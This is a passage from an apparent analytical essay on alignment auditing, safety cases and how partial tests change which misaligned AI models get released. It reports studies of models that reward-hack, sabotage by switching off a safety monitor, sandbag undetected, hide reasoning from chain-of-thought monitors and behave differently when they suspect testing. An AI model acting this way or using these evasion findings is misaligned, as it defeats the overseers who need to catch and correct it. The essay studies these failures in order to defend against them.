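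The retired goal also included a check of training data against Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It targeted egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect. A near miss involves a subtler error, and a model with the same error might not detect it in the data.

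OpenAI has moved towards conditions on training. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".

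The guidelines cover how developers train a model to be aligned, contain it and monitor it. In the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing describes how OpenAI would review the documents. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the training run. After a serious incident, researchers must run experiments to find the root cause and then publish their conclusions, which is close to Hubinger's weaker standard.

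By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It gives particular weight to "monitorability", how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds would never intend to cheat. A monitor that looked for bad intentions would find none, although the AI's written reasoning might reveal its idea of happiness.

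OpenAI has acted on such evidence. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within the limits of a task. The tests measured behaviour, so the decision didn't depend on anyone being able to explain why the model had got worse.

OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern monitorability, but the proposal doesn't settle where the threshold should be or how a company would pass it. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a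 joint standards body by early 2027.

Existing laws rely largely on frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two such laws. Companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a framework that meets certain criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. OpenAI (2026) has published a document explaining how its practices fit both. As the paper describes them, neither law sets a minimum level of understanding.

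Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, under a policy it has since replaced. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, the area where a requirement to understand models might help most with near misses. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company's framework never promised that it would understand its models, failing to understand them would presumably not be a violation.

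## Audits of models with hidden objectives

Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have run several auditing games, in which one team looks for a flaw that another team has planted in a model. The results give some idea of which flaws an auditor could find with current methods.

### The 2025 game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to aim at reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They taught the model this aim partly through documents, then trained it to conceal the aim. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

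Four attempts are too few to show how reliable a method is, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can replay the game as often as researchers like. The agent can chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did.

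Working alone, the agent won the 2025 game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent.

To win, the agent particularly needed interpretability and a way to search the training data by meaning. The search is well suited to finding a flaw that researchers planted with a distinctive set of documents, but if a model learned a slightly wrong idea of happiness from ordinary writing, there would be no such set to find.

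Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it 88% of the time. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent looks for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

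### Which planted behaviours auditors find

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. They took Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained 56 versions of it, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the four learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. One model in each pair saw only examples of evasive answers, while the other was also penalised for confessing.

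An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. An agent could therefore succeed without identifying which guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions did not involve looking inside the model. The best raised the success rate to 58% by having a second AI write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

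Interpretability tools helped with only some models. For models that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had received the same secrecy training but learned from demonstrations. For models with the stricter secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. One tool used a steering vector to make models more honest, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

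This may explain why interpretability was so important in the 2025 game, where the model had also learned from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network.

The results also varied with the behaviour. Chatting with a model was enough for the agent to reliably find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. The table gives the clearest figures for other behaviours. Petri, which appears in two rows, is an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model and reports anything worrying.

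| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri's summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries |
| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders; 15 of 16 with varied text openings |
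| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Rarely | 14 or 15 of 16 when the model wrote the user's messages |

The figures for AI regulation come only from the model that learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can try to label, found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and these prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. None of the interpretability tools helped with the last behaviour in the table. The agent found it when the model, writing as if it were the user, wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic.

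Agents sometimes had relevant evidence but did not reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents took it for sycophancy. People would easily recognise both faults, whereas an auditor looking for a near miss might have to form a hypothesis that nobody has thought of before.

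### Saboteurs in a blind audit

Companies can also test whether their pre-release checks would catch a model that is working against them. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. When an auditing agent asked one of them to fix a crashing safety monitor, the model stopped the crashes by switching off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour.

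A human auditor had two hours to tell the three saboteurs from two harmless models. Petri had already produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The auditor identified all five models correctly and was over 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to harm the company.

Petri's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

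None of the sabotaging models had learned to hide from auditors, and some wrote down their intentions. Treutlein and colleagues say future auditing games should use subtler sabotage, concealed aims and models that can detect when they are being tested.

### Interpretability in 2026 system cards

Audits of released models have no planted answer to check against, but they show how companies use interpretability in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behaviour alone would not have distinguished them from honest mistakes. But the same analysis would find no such awareness in the AI of Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds, because that AI makes an honest mistake.

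Researchers can also use interpretability to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. According to allthings.how's summary of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, its deceptive behaviour rose by more than in earlier models, a finding Anthropic had not fully resolved when it released the model. From the transcripts alone, awareness of testing would have seemed a minor problem.

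OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no interpretability results. It relies on tests of behaviour and on monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Astra was better aligned on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol.

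But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading the chain of thought.

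Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in December Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, partly to find discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

### How reliable interpretability can be

The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it, and that auditing models for deception was out of reach. In a later review of the post, he softened the second claim and said that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability.

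One of his objections is that finding a concept inside a model doesn't show how the model uses it. A model may have a feature for lying because it recognises lies, can lie or is lying now. Finding a feature for suffering is similarly inconclusive, because an AI whose objective had its sign reversed would also have one.

He also doubts that researchers can list every feature and so rule out the dangerous ones. The sparse autoencoders he considered captured only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity. They can also miss behaviour that doesn't occur while researchers are recording. For example, if a model behaves well until it sees a secret trigger, and a sparse autoencoder is trained on its activity without the trigger, he expects no feature for deception to appear.

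Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the original post. He compared it to asking people to list the uses of electricity before anyone knew what electricity was. He argued that interpretability is the most promising way to gain a principled understanding of how neural networks work, which developers need to make AI safe by design. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

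Charbel-Raphaël has since become more optimistic about interpretability. He was surprised by how well simple probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could detect models with secret triggers. He wondered whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

The AuditBench results support his view that other methods are often better at finding a hidden behaviour. The Opus 4.7 result supports using interpretability as an additional check, because interpretability revealed something that the transcripts did not. Axios quotes Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as saying in September 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and needed new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

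An unreliable check can still be useful if it catches hidden goals that other checks miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of hidden goals and an interpretability check misses 60%. If their misses are statistically independent, both checks miss only 12% of hidden goals. If the interpretability check misses every goal that the behavioural tests miss, the figure stays at 20%.

A suspicious result is a good reason to investigate a model. But to meet an understanding requirement, a developer would have to show that the model is safe, and so would need to be able to trust an interpretability check that finds nothing. None of these audits shows that such a check can rule out a hidden goal.

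### Errors that auditors share

The flaws in these games are distinct habits or aims that researchers added to an ordinary model. Some are mild, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, which resembles the sycophancy that OpenAI accidentally trained into GPT-4o. But auditors already regard sycophancy as a fault, so they recognize it as one when they find it.

A near miss may involve a mistaken idea that the auditors share or have never questioned. No published audit appears to have tested this. The nearest example in AuditBench is a model that cares so much about animals that it withholds information from users who might harm them. Agents found this easily through chat. The benchmark has no model that cares too little about animals, and a fair test of one would be hard to build because indifference to farm animals might look like normal behaviour for an assistant.

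Treutlein and colleagues note that a model's Petri score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, because it depends on which difficult situations the tester chooses. But comparing scores will not reveal a blind spot that all the models share.

AI auditors may share blind spots with the models they examine. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the AI evaluators behind that card came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic has tested for a related problem, favouritism. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's ratings of transcripts rose by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when researchers told it that Claude had written them. This is good evidence against favouritism, but an evaluator that doesn't favour its own family could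 still have the same mistaken idea of a good life as the model it audits.

An auditing game could test whether auditors miss errors that they share with a model. Researchers could train one model to count a mind as happy whenever it reports satisfaction with its life, and train another to use a broader idea of happiness. They would ask auditors what each model takes happiness to be and whether either idea is dangerous. The two answers need separate scores, because an auditor might describe the first model's idea perfectly and see nothing wrong with it. AuditBench measures only whether the agent can name the planted behaviour. The proposed game could cover only errors that its designers already recognise.

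### Repairing a model after an audit

Once an audit has found a fault, developers have to remove it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

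The score came from three to five safety benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

*c* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *s* is the new model's score, *b* is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results by taking their geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A model that closed 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent had to raise the model's score on every benchmark to do well.

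The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one other safety benchmark secret from the agents. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri's conversations they reduced almost every failure. When an agent trained on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

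The agents' best methods outperformed the best ideas from 28 human researchers on the seven failures for which the humans had made proposals. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Cheating was detected in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports as successful.

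In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used Petri's conversations instead of public benchmarks and worked on all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours, the best model it had trained had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Training that model took only about 2,400 examples, although the early version had already had some training related to alignment.

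These results are encouraging for faults that people can define and measure, but they don't show that the repaired models had the right values. Every test measured behaviour, so a model could pass because it no longer had the goal of deceiving people or because it had learned not to deceive them in situations like those in the tests. In some extra runs, the researchers accepted only unusual training methods. The winning method for sycophancy did at least as well as the usual ones on the agents' benchmarks, but worse in Petri's conversations, which were a different kind of test.

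A repaired model could also have a fault outside the ten categories. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and they leave detecting and repairing subtle failures to future work. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

A benchmark can contain the error, and an agent that raised the score would train that error in more deeply. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger in using AI to do alignment research. Even if no AI sabotages the work, the research may contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and developers may become confident that a misaligned model is aligned.

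## How a partial test changes which failures get through

A partial test catches some kinds of failure much more reliably than others. Existing audits seem to be partial, because auditors found some planted faults almost every time and others hardly ever. Requiring developers to pass such a test would reduce the number of bad models they released, but it would also change the mix of failures among those that remained. Two published arguments describe how a safety measure can do what its designers intended and still leave people worse off. Both can be adapted to near misses, though neither was written about them.

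### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations on which alignment work to support. It defines alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. It warns of a "dangerous valley", which exists because a developer gets much of the benefit of releasing a system while everyone shares the risk.

They consider a system that would be very profitable but might cause a catastrophe. If it is badly aligned, a catastrophe is so likely that even a selfish developer does not release it. If it is very well aligned, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe. In between, the risk is low enough for the developer to accept but too high for everyone else. Alignment work that only gets the system to this middle range makes a catastrophe more likely.

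To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the developer gains 10 from a release and loses 100 in a catastrophe, so it releases the system if the chance of a catastrophe is below 10%. Society gains 20 and loses 2,000, so it benefits only if the chance is below 1%. The valley is the range from 1% to 10%, where the developer releases the system at an expected loss to society. If researchers cut the chance from 30% to 5%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, and the actual chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to 5%.

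This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by accepting more of the remaining danger, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. It happens only if the danger was deterring someone. If a developer would have released the riskier system anyway, the improvement is simply good. Guest and colleagues add that regulators can also be drawn into the valley, and that the valley can affect decisions about whether to start or continue training, since a capable model may be dangerous before its release.

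Their remedies aim to bring the developer's incentives closer to society's, or to take the decision out of the developer's hands. A government could require a licence for risky systems. Under a "windfall clause", developers would share out any profits above some very high level. Controls on large computing clusters and better protection against theft would limit how many organisations could release a dangerous system, although the computing controls might concentrate power. With such measures in place, Guest and colleagues are confident that alignment work can be very beneficial overall.

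If the scale measures closeness to human values, a near miss is at the bottom of the valley, and a wide miss is on the safe side because a developer can see that it is useless or dangerous. But a developer who knew that its AI would cause astronomical suffering would have little reason to release it, since the developer would probably lose control of the future too. The original argument assumes that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately. In a footnote, Guest and colleagues accept that a developer might also enter the valley without realising it. A developer is more likely to release a near miss this way than knowingly. A windfall clause can't correct an honest mistake, and a licence helps only if the regulator has a better test than the developer.

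The incentive problem returns when the victims are animals or digital minds, because a developer might know about the suffering and still profit from the release, and a regulator answerable to human voters might not object.

Guest and colleagues also discuss a false sense of security, which is closer to the problem of near misses. They describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people evaluating it. Alignment work might also deal with some risks and leave decision-makers unaware of others. For example, a language model might refuse to advise on using viruses as weapons but still advise on using other pathogens that way.

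They suggest that the world may have benefited when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, Sydney, without training it to be less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot's behaviour made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. A test that stopped every obvious failure would also remove such warnings, unless developers had to publish what they rejected.

### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Refusing is the responsible choice, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall later could kill her. They argue that AI safety measures may resemble the chalk, and they set out four premises:

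- AI will have a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths;
- the more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the world to be;
- safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure; and
- people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that people should withhold safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would give up. They don't extend the argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. In a footnote they observe that a climber's fall gets no worse once it is high enough to kill her, but that the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could torture people for eternity instead of killing them.

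Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last improvements are the hardest. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. AI might help with safety as much as it adds to the danger, but the danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the more harm it would do.

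A second reply is that later failures need not be worse, because people can limit the damage, as a net does when a climber falls. The paper answers that nets have the same weaknesses as other safety measures and might also delay the fall. But it grants that some measures both help the climber up and limit the damage if she falls. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would also give her something to grab as she fell, so they could be worth providing even if she fell from higher.

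The third reply concerns failures after the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as large but saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues class this as a challenge to the premise that safety measures raise the power of AI at its first failure, but it challenges the premise before that one, since the first attack does get larger and the world is still better off. They respond that AI disasters aren't fixed in advance like these attacks. A small one might prompt precautions that prevent a large one, and a record without accidents might attract investment that brings the large one sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

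A reader on LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues' paper overlooks the main safety measure people advocate, pausing or halting AI development. A pause would stop the climber where she is. *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, two of whom also wrote the earlier one, comes closer to this idea. It examines four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which involve a plateau in its development.

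A requirement that companies understand their models could pause development, if a company that can't explain its current model doesn't build a stronger one. It could also help companies keep building stronger models, if it leads to better methods for getting models approved.

The argument is weaker if height represents closeness to human values instead of power. Power has no obvious upper limit, but an AI can reach the point where its values are right, and a climber who reaches that summit is safe, so failure is no longer certain. Harm also stops rising steadily with height. It may be greatest just below the summit and almost nothing at the top, much like the near-miss risk on Tomasik's curve. Cappelen and colleagues use a similar image when they discuss the view that even a small chance of utopia is worth the gamble. They imagine a shrinking bullseye surrounded by hazards, which is the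 most worrying version of Byrnes's dartboard.

A test also differs from chalk because it screens climbers without helping any of them climb higher. But developers might lift a model higher by working on it after it fails.

### A worked example

Neither paper calculates how a partial test would change the mix of failures. The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose each attempt to train an advanced AI has a 50% chance of a wide miss, a 10% chance of a near miss and a 40% chance of success. A required test passes 10% of wide misses, 70% of near misses and every success. Out of 100 attempts, an average of 52 would pass, including 5 wide misses, 7 near misses and 40 successes.

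By ordinary standards this is a good test. It never rejects a success, and it catches 48 of the 60 bad models, or 80%. But that average combines a 90% detection rate for wide misses with a 30% rate for near misses. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* argues that alignment evaluations have no measure of their own sensitivity, the share of real failures they catch. With a 97% pass rate and no false alarms, the true failure rate is about 3% if the sensitivity is 99%, and 5% if it is 60%. To judge the effect on near misses, a regulator would need a separate sensitivity for each kind of failure.

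The outcome also depends on what happens to the 48 rejected models. OpenAI similarly held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). After cancelling a release, a developer can abandon the project, train new models until one passes, or patch the rejected model until it passes.

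| Response to a rejected model | Wide miss | Near miss | Success | Nothing built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Abandon it | 5% | 7% | 40% | 48% |
| Retrain until a model passes | 9.6% | 13.5% | 76.9% | 0% |
| Patch it, and a quarter become near misses that pass | 5% | 19% | 40% | 36% |

The last row assumes that developers abandon the rejected models that don't become near misses.

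If developers abandon rejected models, near misses fall from 10% to 7%. Any test that rejects some near misses would reduce them, provided that nobody else releases a model in place of a rejected one. If a rival released an untested model with the original odds each time the test rejected one, near misses would rise to 11.8%.

The chance of at least one near miss grows with the number of developers. If five developers each had an independent 7% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 30%. This is a reason to limit the number of developers, as Guest and colleagues recommend, even if all of them take the test.

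### Training again until a model passes

Retraining raises near misses to 13.5% because the new models take the places of the rejected ones, most of which were wide misses, and some of the new models are near misses that pass. Success becomes much more common too, rising from 40% to 76.9%. The new share of near misses is

new share = old share × (pass rate for near misses / overall pass rate)

which here is 10% × 70/52. Near misses therefore become more likely whenever their pass rate exceeds the overall pass rate. The overall rate itself includes near misses. If *t* is the pass rate for near misses, the condition is *t* > 0.45 + 0.1*t*, so *t* has to be above 50%. This is also the average pass rate of all the other models. A better test that passed only 40% of near misses would reduce their share to 8.2%.

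Near misses fall from 10 to 7 for every 40 successes, but rise from 1 to 7 for every 5 wide misses. Their overall share rises only because the test removes wide misses, so the rise depends on how common wide misses were before the test. Suppose developers usually get close to human values, as Byrnes expects, and the original odds are 10% for a wide miss, 50% for a near miss and 40% for success. Models that aren't near misses then pass 82% of the time on average, and the same test reduces the share of near misses from 50% to 46%.

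The closest published calculation, in the forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, has only two categories, aligned and misaligned. It assumes that 90% of training ideas produce misaligned AIs, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers discard each model that fails and try another idea until one passes, the passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train the model to pass the test, the chance should stay at about 10%, assuming that a small adjustment is enough to turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned one that passes.

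The post compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. Stopping strangers and asking each to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker. Putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation will probably get an answer from the first passer-by, who looks it up.

Real retraining is somewhere between the two. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than choosing at random, so they can gradually learn what satisfies the test. Their attempts also resemble one another. A commenter on the post thought either many alignment ideas would work or almost none would.

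In the extreme case, each developer has a method that always produces the same kind of model, while the test's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. A developer whose method produces only wide misses would then eventually get one through, after ten attempts on average. If every developer kept trying, the final odds would be 50%, 10% and 40% again, and the test would only have caused delay. A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that each failure is evidence against the developer's methods in general. A regulator could use this evidence only if developers had to report every failed attempt.

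### Patching a rejected model

Retraining is expensive. In the example, a developer needs an average of 1.9 attempts, and about one in nine developers would fail three times in a row. According to the reply, companies would be unlikely to discard many training runs if each cost $10 billion. Even a company that knew retraining was more reliable would be tempted to patch instead.

If developers patch rejected models, near misses exceed 10% once more than 6.25% of those models end up as near misses that pass. Three of the 48 rejected models (6.25%) were already near misses, so if developers got just those three to pass without correcting their values, the test would no longer reduce near misses at all. Any further increase would come from wide misses that patching had moved closer to human values.

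The number of successes doesn't affect this threshold. If a patching method turned 60% of rejected models into successes and 10% into near misses, most developers would consider it excellent, but near misses would still rise to 11.8%.

Patching might also leave a model's faults in place and change only its test results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a broadly misaligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. After training on the full set, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests. When researchers added instructions resembling those in the data that had originally corrupted it, it gave such answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. The repair worked well on this measure, but it was less complete than researchers would have concluded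 from the standard tests alone.

Training a model to do well on a test can nevertheless be the better choice, as the reply argues. It may weaken the test but improve the model by more than enough to compensate, especially if developers do it early, before the model's values become hard to change. The reply uses this formula:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate for aligned models / pass rate for misaligned models)

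If training on the test raised the odds of alignment from 1:9 to 4:1 but made every model pass, the final odds would be 4:1, compared with 1:1 in the earlier example, where the developer discarded models until one passed. But the formula doesn't distinguish near misses from wide misses, so a developer could improve the odds of alignment while increasing near misses.

A test can also be worse than no test if misaligned models pass it more often than aligned ones. For example, a test that rewarded models for admitting few mistakes might favour one that never admitted any. Trial users' ratings had a similar effect at OpenAI in 2025, favouring the flattering version of GPT-4o over its predecessor.

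### How much worse a near miss would have to be

Retraining reduces the share of failures from 60% to 23%, so people with an extinction-focused view would welcome it. For people with a suffering-focused view, whether it helps depends on how bad a near miss is compared with a wide miss. Suppose a wide miss causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss *k* units, and a success none. Expected suffering is 0.5 + 0.1*k* without the test and 0.096 + 0.135*k* with retraining. Retraining therefore increases expected suffering only if *k* is above about 11.7.

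Nobody knows whether *k* is that large, and Tomasik isn't even sure that it is above 1. The average could depend almost entirely on rare cases. If one near miss in a thousand had a reversed goal and caused 100,000 times as much suffering as a wide miss, those cases alone would bring the average to 100. The calculation would then depend on how often the test passed AIs with reversed goals, which would be hard to infer from a 70% pass rate for near misses in general.

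A success might also involve suffering, for instance if it preserved factory farming. If a success causes *s* units of suffering, retraining raises expected suffering when *k* is above about 11.7 − 10.7*s*. The threshold falls to 10.6 at *s* = 0.1 and to 6.3 at *s* = 0.5. If a success is as bad as a wide miss, retraining raises expected suffering whenever a near miss is worse than either. A success could instead prevent suffering that would otherwise continue, such as that of wild animals. If it prevented half a unit, the threshold would rise to 17.

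Abandoning rejected models reduces expected suffering however large *k* is, as long as the world without them contains no extra suffering. If a rival releases an untested model in place of each rejected one, the threshold is 11.7 again, because the released models are a mixture of tested models that passed and untested ones. Patching has the lowest threshold in the table. If a quarter of rejected models become near misses that pass, and developers abandon the rest, expected suffering rises once *k* is above 5.

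### Adding a second test

In a footnote, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that a few decent tests could be as good as one very good test if they were independent. Suppose the developers in the example add a second test with the same pass rates and retrain until a model passes both. If the two tests err independently, only 1% of wide misses and 49% of near misses pass both. The final share of near misses is 10.8%, still slightly above the original 10%, while wide misses fall to 1.1%. A third independent test would reduce near misses to 7.9%. If the second test makes the same errors as the first, it changes nothing and near misses stay at 13.5%.

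The two tests might also make different errors about wide misses but the same errors about near misses. This is plausible if their designers use different methods but have the same mistaken idea of a good life. Adding the second test to the first then lowers wide misses to 1.1% but raises near misses to 14.7%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far safety methods share weaknesses. They calculate that if ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the methods always failed together, the chance would be 10%.

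Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as early deception by the model or sudden jumps in its abilities. Three inexpensive methods share nearly all their weaknesses: training a model on people's ratings, training it on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Representation engineering, which finds and alters directions in a model's internal activity, has a different pattern of weaknesses. Their table lists two, early deception and dangerous generalisation from training, although they discuss only the first. They think it could work well with debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, because debate might expose deception.

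This gives limited support for using interpretability alongside other methods. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reason about the overlaps without measuring them. They also compare ways of making a model safe, not ways of testing it. Their seven conditions don't include researchers being mistaken about what the model should value. Researchers who made that mistake might reward the wrong values in training, look for them inside the model and favour them when judging a debate, and all three methods would then fail together.

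A second test aimed specifically at near misses could reduce suffering more than another general one, even if it caught no wide misses. Suppose it passes half of the near misses that passed the first test, and every success. With retraining, near misses fall to 7.2%, compared with 10.8% for the independent general test. But wide misses remain at 10.3%, so the total share of failures is 17.5% instead of 11.9%. People focused on preventing extinction would choose the general test. People who want to minimise suffering would choose the specific one if they thought a near miss was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wide miss.

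## Emergent misalignment and the tools for editing a model's character

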